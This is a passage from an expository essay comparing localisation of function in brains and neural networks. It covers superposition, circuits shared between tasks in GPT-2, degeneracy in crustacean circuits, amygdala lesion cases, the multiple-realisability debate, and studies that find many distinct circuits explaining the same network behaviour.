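Imaging alone can't show whether a region contributes to the tasks that activate it. Westlin, Theriault and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the study of brain-behavior relationships by revisiting basic assumptions*, describe an experiment that tested this for touch. After sighted people wore blindfolds for a prolonged period, touch activated their visual cortex more than it did in people who had not worn blindfolds. When the experimenters disrupted the visual cortex with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses to interfere with activity in a small area, only the blindfolded group got worse at telling Braille patterns apart.

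The drop in performance shows that activity in the blindfolded group's visual cortex contributed to the task. It is unlikely that every Braille task depends on the visual cortex, because then both groups should have got worse. Westlin and colleagues mention another experiment in which activity in the primary visual cortex differed depending on which finger someone touched. Such signals may be present in everyone without being used, since the people without blindfolds did not seem to need them.

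The stimulation experiment showed that some computation in the visual cortex mattered, but not whether the visual cortex has one operation or several. It might have a single operation that compares fine spatial patterns from either the eyes or the fingers, which would be reuse. Or it might have acquired an additional operation for touch. To find out, an experimenter would have to compare the computation used in vision with the one used in touch.

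### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

In artificial networks, even a single neuron can respond to several unrelated features, which are properties of the input such as being in French or mentioning a colour. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's activations, and these directions are not all perpendicular.

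Suppose that two neurons have to store three features. The strengths of the features are x₁, x₂ and x₃. A strength is zero when the feature is absent and positive when it is present. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is the feature's effect on neuron 1 and the second is its effect on neuron 2. Together the neurons hold the sum h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. (In this simple model their values can be negative.)

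To read out a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of h with that feature's arrow, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. It then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the other arrows it is −0.5. The readout for feature 1 is therefore:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃)

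The readouts for features 2 and 3 have the same form. If every feature that is present has a strength of 1, the results are:

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network reads it out perfectly, because the ReLU removes the interference of −0.5 in the outputs for the other two. When two are present, interference reduces each to half strength. When all three are present, their arrows cancel and the network recovers none of them. Neuron 1 responds to all three features, so someone who recorded only from that neuron would call it polysemantic.

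The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a neuron each and drop feature 3. Which arrangement is better depends on how often the features occur. Let each be present with probability p, independently of the others, and measure the squared error of the readouts. Dropping feature 3 costs 1 whenever it is present, so the average cost is p. The overlapping arrangement costs nothing when one feature is present, 0.5 when two are and 3 when all three are, so the average cost is:

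3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

| Probability of each feature | Cost of dropping feature 3 | Cost of overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00015 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.0165 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.56 |

Overlap causes errors only when features occur together, and as features become rarer, their co-occurrence becomes rarer much faster. When features are present 1% of the time, overlap causes about 66 times less error than dropping a feature. Above about 46%, dropping a feature causes less error. Most properties of a text are rare. For example, few sentences mention a necklace, and fewer mention both a necklace and a court ruling.

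The theory comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, sometimes arranging them in regular shapes such as the triangle above.

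Superposition is harder to test in a real language model than in a toy network, where the experimenters choose the features, because nobody has a full list of the real model's features. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for more than 100 chosen features in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023). They measured how well small sets of neurons predicted whether each feature was present. In early layers, they found features that depended on combinations of neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated things, as superposition predicts. In middle layers, some features seemed to have a neuron of their own, including one for French text. Superposition therefore appears to occur in real models, but not to affect every neuron equally.

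A polysemantic neuron does not fit easily into any of the three kinds. It is closest to having several operations, because its activity contributes to unrelated tasks in unrelated ways. But neuron 1 always responds to its inputs by the same rule, and the three features share it only because there is no room for a third neuron. If we treat directions as the components instead of neurons, each component in the example has a single function. Attempts to find units with one meaning start from this idea.

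Sharing has real effects for a researcher who treats neurons as the components. Setting neuron 1 in the example to zero removes feature 1, while features 2 and 3 still come out at 0.75 when they occur alone. The ablation therefore makes neuron 1 look essential to feature 1 and mildly useful for the other two. This result is correct, but it does not show that the three features are related.

### Attention heads shared between two tasks

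When Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit, they did not know whether its heads were useful for anything else. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task in which the model reads a list of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of one of them. They used path patching to trace both circuits in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model Wang and colleagues had studied.

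The two circuits contain 32 heads in total, and 25 of these (78%) belong to both. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of the same sizes would share only about two. The shared heads include those that detect repeated words and the mover heads, which copy a word to the output. The circuits differ mainly in how they select the right word. IOI relies on three inhibition heads and on a "negative mover" head, which directly lowers the score of the repeated name. In Colored Objects, three other heads direct the mover heads towards the right colour.

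This is good evidence of reuse. The mover heads copy names in one task and colours in the other, so they can be described in both as copying whatever they attend to. Shared support is a poor explanation, because the overlap was much smaller for other tasks. One task was to complete a year so that it came later than another year. Of the 18 components in that circuit, three also belonged to the IOI circuit and four to the Colored Objects circuit. Another task was to name capital cities, and 4 of 16 components were common to all three circuits. The heads that recurred were mostly mover heads and induction heads, which perform operations that these tasks could plausibly need.

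Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the heads would work together in the new task as they do in IOI. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions right. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over both right and wrong colours. When the experimenters forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The experimenters had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, so the rise in accuracy is less informative than the effect on the mover heads. The mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as the account of IOI predicts.

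Merullo and colleagues found less overlap in larger models. Of the ten heads with the most direct influence on the output in each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none were in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the heads that mattered most for IOI in GPT-2 XL did the same job in Colored Objects, although other heads had more influence on the answer there. Comparing only the most important heads in each task can therefore miss components that perform the same operation in both.

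### Shared and composed circuits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small transformer with 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. They then searched for each operation's circuit, the set of activations it needed. For most pairs of circuits, the shared activations made up 20 to 30% of all the activations in the two circuits combined. Some of this overlap could be due to chance, because the largest circuit contained 39% of the model's activations, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 24% by the same measure.

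The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting had the largest overlap in activations, at 36 to 42%, but were worse than most at doing one another's tasks. The overlap alone does not explain why they share many activations without sharing much ability. The circuit for copying was the smallest, and the other circuits contained most of it. The circuits for swapping and for repeating a string could also copy. Copying is part of what those tasks require, so this looks like reuse.

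If circuits consist of reusable parts, we should be able to combine them. Mondorf and colleagues merged the circuits for repeating and reversing a string and tested the result on a third task, writing out a string and then its last symbol again. Neither circuit could do this alone, but the merged circuit succeeded 78% of the time. However, the reversing circuit's score on its own task fell from 96% to 45% when they merged it with the circuit for swapping. They suggest that merging may shift the activations towards a state in which the network performs another task it has learned. If so, the 78% is weaker evidence for modular parts than it first appears.

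Two tasks can also share components because they have the same kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that a set of heads chosen on a symbolic task had some effect on a version of the task in ordinary language. But both versions required a yes or no, so the shared heads might weigh the evidence in both or only help to produce the answer. Either would be reuse, but of different operations. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies the tendency of language models to repeat material from the prompt. Searches on different kinds of relation returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly included a common component that influenced all the relations. This rules out a separate module for each relation, but the common component could be a reused operation or more general support.

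Components that recur in unrelated tasks are the best candidates for shared support. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that earlier studies of overlap did not check whether a shared component was part of a shared algorithm or was simply necessary for everything. They found that 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B were in the circuits for all six of their tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. This is consistent with GPT-2 small failing at IOI without most of its MLP blocks. But an MLP block is large enough to hold many unrelated features, so two tasks could need the same block for different reasons. The block would then only appear to provide shared support, and dividing it more finely would show separate contributions.

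Some heads do change what they contribute from one task to another. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for heads whose output names the task. They converted each head's output into the words it made more likely, and counted a head if, in at least 10% of the prompts, any of the top ten words described the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it. One head promoted words such as "cities" when the model had to name a capital, and "companies" when the model had to name the maker of a product.

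We could describe this head as always signalling the kind of answer required, which would make it a case of reuse, or as signalling "city" in one task and "company" in another, which would be two functions. The more general description is useful because it suggests what to look for in a task that asks for a currency or a language, but it omits the particular signal the model needs in order to answer. Yang and colleagues showed this by copying the activations of the same heads from one prompt to another. Activations from prompts for the same task made correct answers more likely, while activations from a related task did not have the same effect. To predict what the head contributes on a given occasion, a researcher needs to know the task as well as the head. The same is true of the heads Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) studied in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, which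 responded to different facts in the same prompt when the task changed.

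## One function from several structures in nervous systems

When several structures can perform the same function, removing one of them may change nothing. The evidence for this is strong in the small circuits of crabs and molluscs but much weaker for regions of the human brain.

### Degeneracy, redundancy and multiple realisability

In 2001 the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished degeneracy from redundancy by structure: degenerate elements differ, while redundant ones are identical. Rathour and Narayanan (2019), in *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity*, quote a further part of the definition: in other contexts, degenerate elements may do different things. Multiple realisability is a philosophical thesis, according to which creatures with quite different physical make-ups could have the same mental state. One example of each shows the difference:

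- Different antibodies can bind to the same antigen. They are degenerate but not redundant, because their structures differ. Binding is not a mental state, so the philosophical thesis does not cover it.
- A person's two kidneys are redundant but not degenerate, because they have the same structure and do the same work.
- An alien made of silicon that could feel pain would be a case of multiple realisability. But it is hypothetical, so it does not make any structure in a real brain degenerate.

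Degeneracy and multiple realisability can overlap. Figdor (2010) argues in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions* that when two different brain areas really support the same cognitive function, this is usually a case of both.

Experimenters can test for degeneracy by removing the candidate components separately and then together. Figdor describes a case in fruit flies in which deleting either of two genes, which code for dissimilar proteins, causes no gross abnormality in the nervous system, but deleting both causes major defects. Figdor also defines an order of degeneracy, the smallest number of areas that must be damaged before performance suffers. This number can be lower than the number of systems able to perform the task. For example, if one network uses areas A and B and another uses A and C, damage to A alone disables both.

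### Three forms of degeneracy

In *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004), Noppeney, Friston and Price distinguish three ways in which several systems can support one function. Two systems may be active together in the same brain, one may stay latent while the other does the work, or different people may rely on different systems. Each should leave its own pattern in brain scans and lesion data:

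| Form | Scans of healthy people | Damage to one system |
|---|---|---|
| Active together | Both systems are active | Performance survives, and fails only if both are damaged |
| Latent | Only one system is active | Performance survives or recovers, and the other system becomes active |
| Different across people | Different people activate different systems | Performance fails in some people but not in others |

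A region that is active during a task but contributes nothing to it is easy to mistake for one of two systems working together, because in both cases people can still do the task without that region. Only damage to both candidate regions can distinguish the two cases.

Noppeney, Friston and Price therefore recommend alternating between methods. Researchers scan healthy people to find candidate regions, then test patients with damage to those regions. If the patients can still do the task, researchers scan them to see which regions they use instead. Figdor describes a 2002 study in which Price and Friston did something similar with tasks such as naming pictures. The patients had damage in areas that healthy people activated, yet they performed at normal levels, and their scans showed activity in entirely different areas. Price and Friston concluded that none of the areas active in healthy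 people were necessary. A latent system would explain this result, but it would also occur if some of the activity in healthy people had never contributed to the task.

Results like these undermine a plan for locating each function in the brain. As Genon and colleagues explain, researchers had hoped that lesions would identify the regions necessary for a function and that scans would identify the sufficient ones. If a function is degenerate, there may be no region that is both necessary and sufficient for it.

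Marder (2023) points out in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* that if a group scan shows two active areas, some people may be using one and the rest the other. In *Identification of degenerate neuronal systems based on intersubject variability*, Noppeney, Penny and colleagues looked for separate clusters in the differences between people instead of treating those differences as noise. A person may also switch systems from one trial to the next. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *A Computational Neural Model for Mapping Degenerate Neural Architectures* that people can complete the same memory task with different memory systems.

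A lesion can impair performance even when degeneracy is present, because degeneracy does not guarantee compensation, as Rathour and Narayanan warn. The remaining parts could support the function in another configuration, but the animal may never reach it after the loss.

### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

The stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons, drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in the order PD, LP, PY. The PD neurons and a neuron called AB act as a pacemaker. They inhibit the LP and PY neurons, which rebound and fire when the inhibition stops. LP rebounds before PY because the pacemaker inhibits LP mainly through a fast synapse and PY mainly through a slow one.

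Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely an animal has to set the properties of this circuit. They modelled it with three neurons (the pacemaker, LP and PY) and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, making 150 combinations of neurons. The versions differed in their ion channels, the pores that carry current across the membrane. Four of the synapses could take five strengths and the three synapses onto PY could take six, making 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synapses. Strengths ranged from zero to 100 nanosiemens (nS), enough to dominate the receiving neuron. The researchers simulated every combination of neurons and synapses and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

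| Criterion | Circuits | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All simulated circuits | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Bursts in the right order, with a pause after the pacemaker's burst | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Also within the lobsters' range on 15 measures of timing | 452,516 | 2.2% |

Even the 2.2% of circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The exception, the synapse from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nS in only 0.1% of these circuits and is also weak in real animals.

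Real lobsters vary, so the 15 ranges were fairly wide; a cycle, for example, could last from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. Prinz and colleagues therefore chose a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and looked for all the circuits within 10% of each on every measure. They found 534 matches for the fast circuit, 633 for the medium and 207 for the slow. Within each group, most synapses still varied over the full range.

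About 98% of the circuits failed the test, so not just any settings will do. A synapse could have almost any strength, but only if the circuit's other properties suited it. Circuits with the same synapses but different neurons often produced very different rhythms, so the strength of one synapse is usually little help in predicting what the circuit will do.

Every working circuit had the same three kinds of neuron, but with different settings. Explanation by localisation therefore still works when it says that the pacemaker sets the tempo, and the simulations support this, because the fast, medium and slow groups used different versions of the pacemaker. An explanation that cites the exact strength of a synapse might hold for one lobster but not another. The simulations show that many different settings can produce the same rhythm, but leave open whether entirely different neurons could.

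The simulations show which circuits could work, but they do not establish which ones lobsters have. The model leaves out two kinds of neuron, and the number of working circuits it finds depends on which synaptic strengths the researchers tried. A real circuit also has to keep working while chemical modulators change its properties, which may rule out some of the solutions. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether a database of models could settle how nervous systems are built. Direct measurements have since answered part of this criticism. Marder reports that the conductances and channel gene expression of the same identified neuron vary two- to sixfold between animals. This variation is substantial, but much smaller than the range the simulated synapses covered.

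Such variation can make an average misleading. Marder describes 164 model neurons that all fired one spike per burst. When the modellers built a neuron with the average conductances of those 164, it fired three spikes per burst.

### Circuits that come apart under stress

If two animals produce the same rhythm with different circuit settings, a large enough disturbance should reveal the difference. Temperature is a good test because it affects every protein in the circuit, but not equally. Biologists measure the effect with the Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10°C. The Q10 of many biological processes lies between 1.5 and 4, so heating can upset the balance between channels that normally work together.

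In the crab *Cancer borealis*, the circuit's neurons keep almost the same relative timing between 7 and 23°C, although the rhythm gets faster, according to *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes* (2012). At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, and Marder reports that the breakdown looks different in each animal. The breakdown temperature also depends on the animal's history. All the animals looked normal at the laboratory's usual 11°C, but by 31°C preparations from 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity, while those from 2012 and 2021, when the sea had been warmer, still produced robust rhythms.

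Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, reproduced this in a model of the pacemaker. Versions that behaved very similarly at 11°C diverged when heated and could fail in two different ways, depending on their settings at 11°C. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, varied acidity as well as temperature. Changing the acidity made little visible difference until the circuits were close to breaking down, but at extreme acidity or alkalinity they broke down at lower temperatures.

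Heat also narrows the set of workable solutions. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* describes 36 model circuits that could keep their rhythm as the temperature rose. Each needed suitable values for 31 conductances and 24 Q10s, which were virtually impossible to find at random, so the modellers used an optimisation procedure. Most of the circuits that passed the 2004 test might therefore fail in an animal that lives through warm and cold weather.

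An experiment on the sea slug *Tritonia diomedea* identifies which hidden difference causes a particular kind of breakdown, which the crab experiments do not. The animal escapes predators by swimming, and *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability* reports that cutting a bundle of fibres connecting the two sides of its brain disables swimming in about half of animals. Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014), in *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, traced this difference between animals to the strength of one inhibitory synapse. They then used a dynamic clamp, which injects current to imitate a stronger or weaker synapse. Changing the strength altered how badly the lesion impaired the swimming pattern but had no effect on the pattern in an intact circuit.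 This is direct evidence that settings can differ without affecting normal behaviour.

Recovery from the same lesion is closer to Noppeney, Friston and Price's latent form. *Recruitment of Polysynaptic Connections Underlies Functional Recovery of a Neural Circuit* reports that neurons from outside the usual swimming circuit are recruited after the damage, and that animals that recruit more of them recover better. The components change as well as their settings, so a localisation made before the injury would omit some of the neurons that matter afterwards.

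### Fear without an amygdala

The best-known human cases involve the amygdala, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that neuroscientists have long associated with fear. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition, can fill the amygdala with calcium deposits on both sides while leaving most of the brain intact. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* describes a patient known as S.M., who could not identify fear in photographs of faces or draw a frightened face, though she could draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted ones.

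The identical twins A.M. and B.G. also have Urbach-Wiethe disease, with similarly extensive amygdala damage, yet only one of them had trouble recognising fearful faces. This suggests that a person can recognise fear without a working amygdala, but two people are weak evidence of how common this is. Their medical histories also differ. According to *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test*, one twin had a seizure at the age of 12 and took medication until 2006, while the other never had seizures.

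Whether the amygdala is necessary also depends on the task. Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2013), in *Unimpaired discrimination of fearful prosody after amygdala lesion*, found that the twins A.M. and B.G. could both recognise fear in a tone of voice. In 2015 the same researchers asked the twins and 16 healthy people to search for a face in a crowd (*Impaired threat prioritisation after selective bilateral amygdala lesions*). The healthy people found angry faces faster than happy ones, but the twins found happy faces faster. So the brain may have another way to recognise fear but no adequate substitute for the amygdala in prioritising threatening faces.

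Even the larger groups of patients with amygdala damage are small. *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion* mentions nine patients who, as a group, had the most trouble recognising fear and none recognising happiness. *The Basolateral Amygdalae and Frontotemporal Network Functions for Threat Perception* reports that five patients with damage to one part of the amygdala showed more activity in some prefrontal areas than 12 healthy people did when they saw threatening figures. Those areas may be compensating for the damage or just reacting to the loss of a signal.

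The age at which someone loses the amygdala may also matter. People who lose it later in life can recognise fearful faces normally, so some researchers have suggested that it is needed for learning what fear looks like but not for using that knowledge. On that view, S.M. never had the chance to learn what fear looks like. The amygdala would then have a definite function during development, but later recognition would depend on other structures in everyone.

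### The dispute over reduction

Hilary Putnam, in 1967, and Jerry Fodor, in the 1970s, used multiple realisability, the idea that different physical states can realise the same mental state, to argue against reducing psychology to the physical sciences. If pain were identical to a certain type of brain state, only creatures in that state could be in pain. But a creature with a very different nervous system could presumably be in pain too, so pain cannot be that type of state. Fodor argued that a psychological law about pain would likewise cover physical states with little in common, so no single physical law could replace it.

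William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that philosophers had described minds in less detail than brains. Philosophers, they said, would count hunger in two species as one state despite great differences in behaviour, but count the brains as different because of much smaller physical differences. Bechtel and Mundale argued that multiple realisation stops looking plausible when we describe minds and brains in equal detail. They also pointed out that neuroscientists match areas of the macaque brain to areas of the human brain, and that knowledge of the brain has helped psychologists divide up mental capacities. In their view, neither practice would make sense if different structures often realised the same function.

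Figdor answers that neuroscientists proposed degeneracy to explain their data, so they can hardly be assuming that it never happens. If degeneracy is true, researchers also still need information about the brain to find out which structures serve a function. Areas that match across species do not necessarily do the same thing. In macaques, visual area V3 is moderately sensitive to motion and V3A is not, while in humans it is the other way round.

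That example also shows why the dispute over grain is difficult to settle. Researchers named the human areas by how they map the visual field. A reviewer suggested swapping the two names to match the macaque areas' sensitivity to motion. The swap would have made the mapping one-to-one without any new discovery about the brain. Figdor accepts that degeneracy depends on the level of description, and that claiming it exists becomes trivial if we may pair any description of function with any description of structure. But neuroscientists use several criteria together to identify areas, including cell types and connections, and nobody can know in advance which should take priority when they conflict.

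Bechtel and Mundale's objection works well against some of the evidence. If we describe the lobster circuit by its neurons and wiring instead of its exact synaptic strengths, most of the variety disappears. The objection works less well against the evidence from Price and Friston's patients, who used different brain areas for the same tasks, because an area is already a coarse unit. Figdor therefore shows that multiple realisation in the brain is a serious empirical hypothesis, but not that it is common. Even if Putnam and Fodor are right, and an alien could feel pain without a human brain, a claim about which structures produce pain in humans could still be true.

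### Equal scores and equal functions

Another objection is that different structures may produce the same test results while having different functions. On a common model of reading aloud, for example, readers can go from print to speech by recognising a whole word or by converting its letters into sounds. Both routes work for regular words, so a test that used only regular words would suggest that two structures share one function. But only whole-word recognition works for an irregular word like "chef", and only letter-to-sound conversion works for an invented word like "mave". Figdor describes patients who have trouble with one of these kinds of word but not the other. The routes therefore do different things, and a cautious researcher would count a function as multiply realised only if different structures carry out the same steps.

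The objection is weaker against the lobster simulations, where circuits with very different settings matched on 15 measures at once. The crab circuits failed differently in the heat, but that does not have to mean they had different functions all along. Any two structures will probably behave differently under some condition. If every such difference meant a different function, degeneracy would be impossible by definition, and no experiment could bear on it. Edelman and Gally's definition avoids this problem by allowing degenerate elements to differ in other contexts.

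Researchers need to say which conditions and which details of the output matter before they compare structures. Rathour and Narayanan give the example of neurons in the hippocampus that resonate, meaning they respond most strongly to inputs at a certain frequency. Several kinds of ion channel can produce resonance. If a neuron has two of them, it stops resonating only when it loses both, so the channels are degenerate with respect to resonance. But if the function is defined as resonance at an exact frequency, losing either channel could change it.

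## Several circuits for one behaviour in neural networks

Alternative circuits are easier to look for in an artificial network than in a brain, because a researcher can remove any part, run the network again and put the part back. Some alternatives appear only after damage. Others may exist in the intact network, but this is harder to show, because a search can find subgraphs that produce the behaviour on their own even if the network does not rely on them.

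### Compensation after damage

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, other heads took over copying the right name to the output. They called these "backup name mover heads" because they do not normally do this. Ablating the name movers therefore makes them look less important than they are, and a search for the circuit gives a different result once some heads are removed.

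McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because replacing the output removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

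Two things explained the difference. When they ablated an important attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more. The late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less. An example with invented numbers shows how this works:

| Part | Contribution in the intact network | Contribution after ablating layer A |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer A | +3 | 0 |
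| Later attention layer B | +1 | +2 |
| Late MLP blocks | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 |

Layer A has a direct effect of 3, but removing it lowers the score by only 1 because a later layer makes up the other 2. In the real model, too, the compensation was only partial on average. Dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, does not explain the compensation, because the model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the later layer only made up the lost score or also replaced information that other layers needed.

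Backup heads resemble the latent form of degeneracy that Noppeney, Friston and Price describe, in which a second system takes over when the first fails. They do not show that the intact network has two circuits that both do the task.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

The surest way to find out whether a network has only one explanation is to check every candidate, which is feasible only in very small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are zeros and ones. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

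An explanation of this network has to give an algorithm and say which neurons carry out each step. XOR has many algorithms, including these two:

- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

They always give the same answer but calculate different things on the way:

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
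| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry its intermediate values. Suppose a group of neurons seems to carry "a AND b". The researcher runs the network on the inputs 1 and 1, for which this value is 1 and the output is 0, then replaces the group's activations with those from a run on 1 and 0, for which the value is 0. In the algorithm, "a OR b" is still 1 but "a AND b" is now 0, so the output should change to 1. If the network and the algorithm give the same output after every possible swap, the mapping between them is perfect.

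Méloux and colleagues listed 56 algorithms for XOR that a network of this depth could implement. In this example they tested only two of them and found 159 perfect mappings, even after excluding any mapping contained in a broader one. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the test did not narrow the possibilities to one algorithm or to one location.

The other strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Testing every possible subnetwork on its own revealed 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each neuron in a circuit can then be read as a logic gate, often in more than one way. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.6 when one is 1, and 1.2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if anything above 0.3 counts as a 1, but AND if the cut-off is 0.9. A neuron's reading has to fit those of the neurons that feed into it, but the 85 circuits still allowed 45,543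 complete interpretations, an average of about 536 each.

These totals probably overstate the variety, because adding a harmless connection to a working subnetwork may give another that works and counts as a separate circuit. The 159 mappings are stronger evidence, because they passed interventions on the network itself and support two different algorithms. But XOR has only four possible inputs, to which the experimenters added a little noise, so even a perfect test covers few situations.

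Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four functions. Language models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer alternatives than their size suggests, but these experiments cannot show how many. Choosing by simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one.

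### Pushing circuits apart in GPT-2

A language model has too many subgraphs to check one by one, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit in GPT-2 small and then searched for another while penalising any reuse of the first circuit's edges. An edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one, and GPT-2 small has about 32,500 of them.

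The search gives each edge e an adjustable score l_e. A function σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which is roughly the chance of keeping the edge. The search then adjusts the scores to make this sum as small as possible:

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap(R)

The fidelity term is small when the subgraph does the task, and the sparsity term is small when it has few edges. The completeness term is small when the rest of the network cannot do the task without it. Each λ sets how much its term matters. The overlap term is new:

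L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) × (sum of σ(l_e) over the edges in R)

R is the set of edges in the circuit already found, and |E| is the number of edges in the network. Suppose a network has ten edges and R contains two of them. If the new search keeps each of those two with probability 0.9, the penalty is 0.18. If the probability is 0.1, the penalty is 0.02. Edges outside R do not add to the penalty.

To test a subgraph, Chen and colleagues set all the other edges to zero. They counted an answer as correct if the right name was more probable than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. For IOI they found these two subgraphs:

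| | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy on its own | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the network without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

A and B share 96 of the 2,351 edges they contain between them, or 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9%. On the other benchmarks, which test grammar and code completion, pairs of subgraphs overlapped by 5 to 11% and scored at least 91%.

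A and B share a much larger proportion of their components than of their edges, so they clearly differ more in how components are connected than in which components they include. A contains 68% of the network's components and B contains 73%. Of the components in A or B, 64% are in both. Random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54%, so this is weak evidence that particular components matter. A subgraph that includes over two thirds of the network's components also does little to localise the behaviour.

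The last row of the table is evidence against A and B being independent. When A is missing, the rest of the network still contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, yet it does no better than guessing. Either B cannot work without the 96 edges it shares with A, or it works only when most of the edges outside B are switched off.

### The three-edge subgraph

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The 20 subgraphs contained 7,382 different edges, of which only 11 (0.15%) were in every subgraph. When they left out the penalty and varied only the random starting point, 20 of 6,560 edges were in every subgraph. They concluded that the searches were not converging on a common core.

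However, the 11 shared edges alone can do the task with over 90% accuracy. The shared percentage would be just as low if every subgraph contained the same small mechanism plus some 900 edges that hardly mattered, so the figure of 0.15% is not evidence of 20 different mechanisms.

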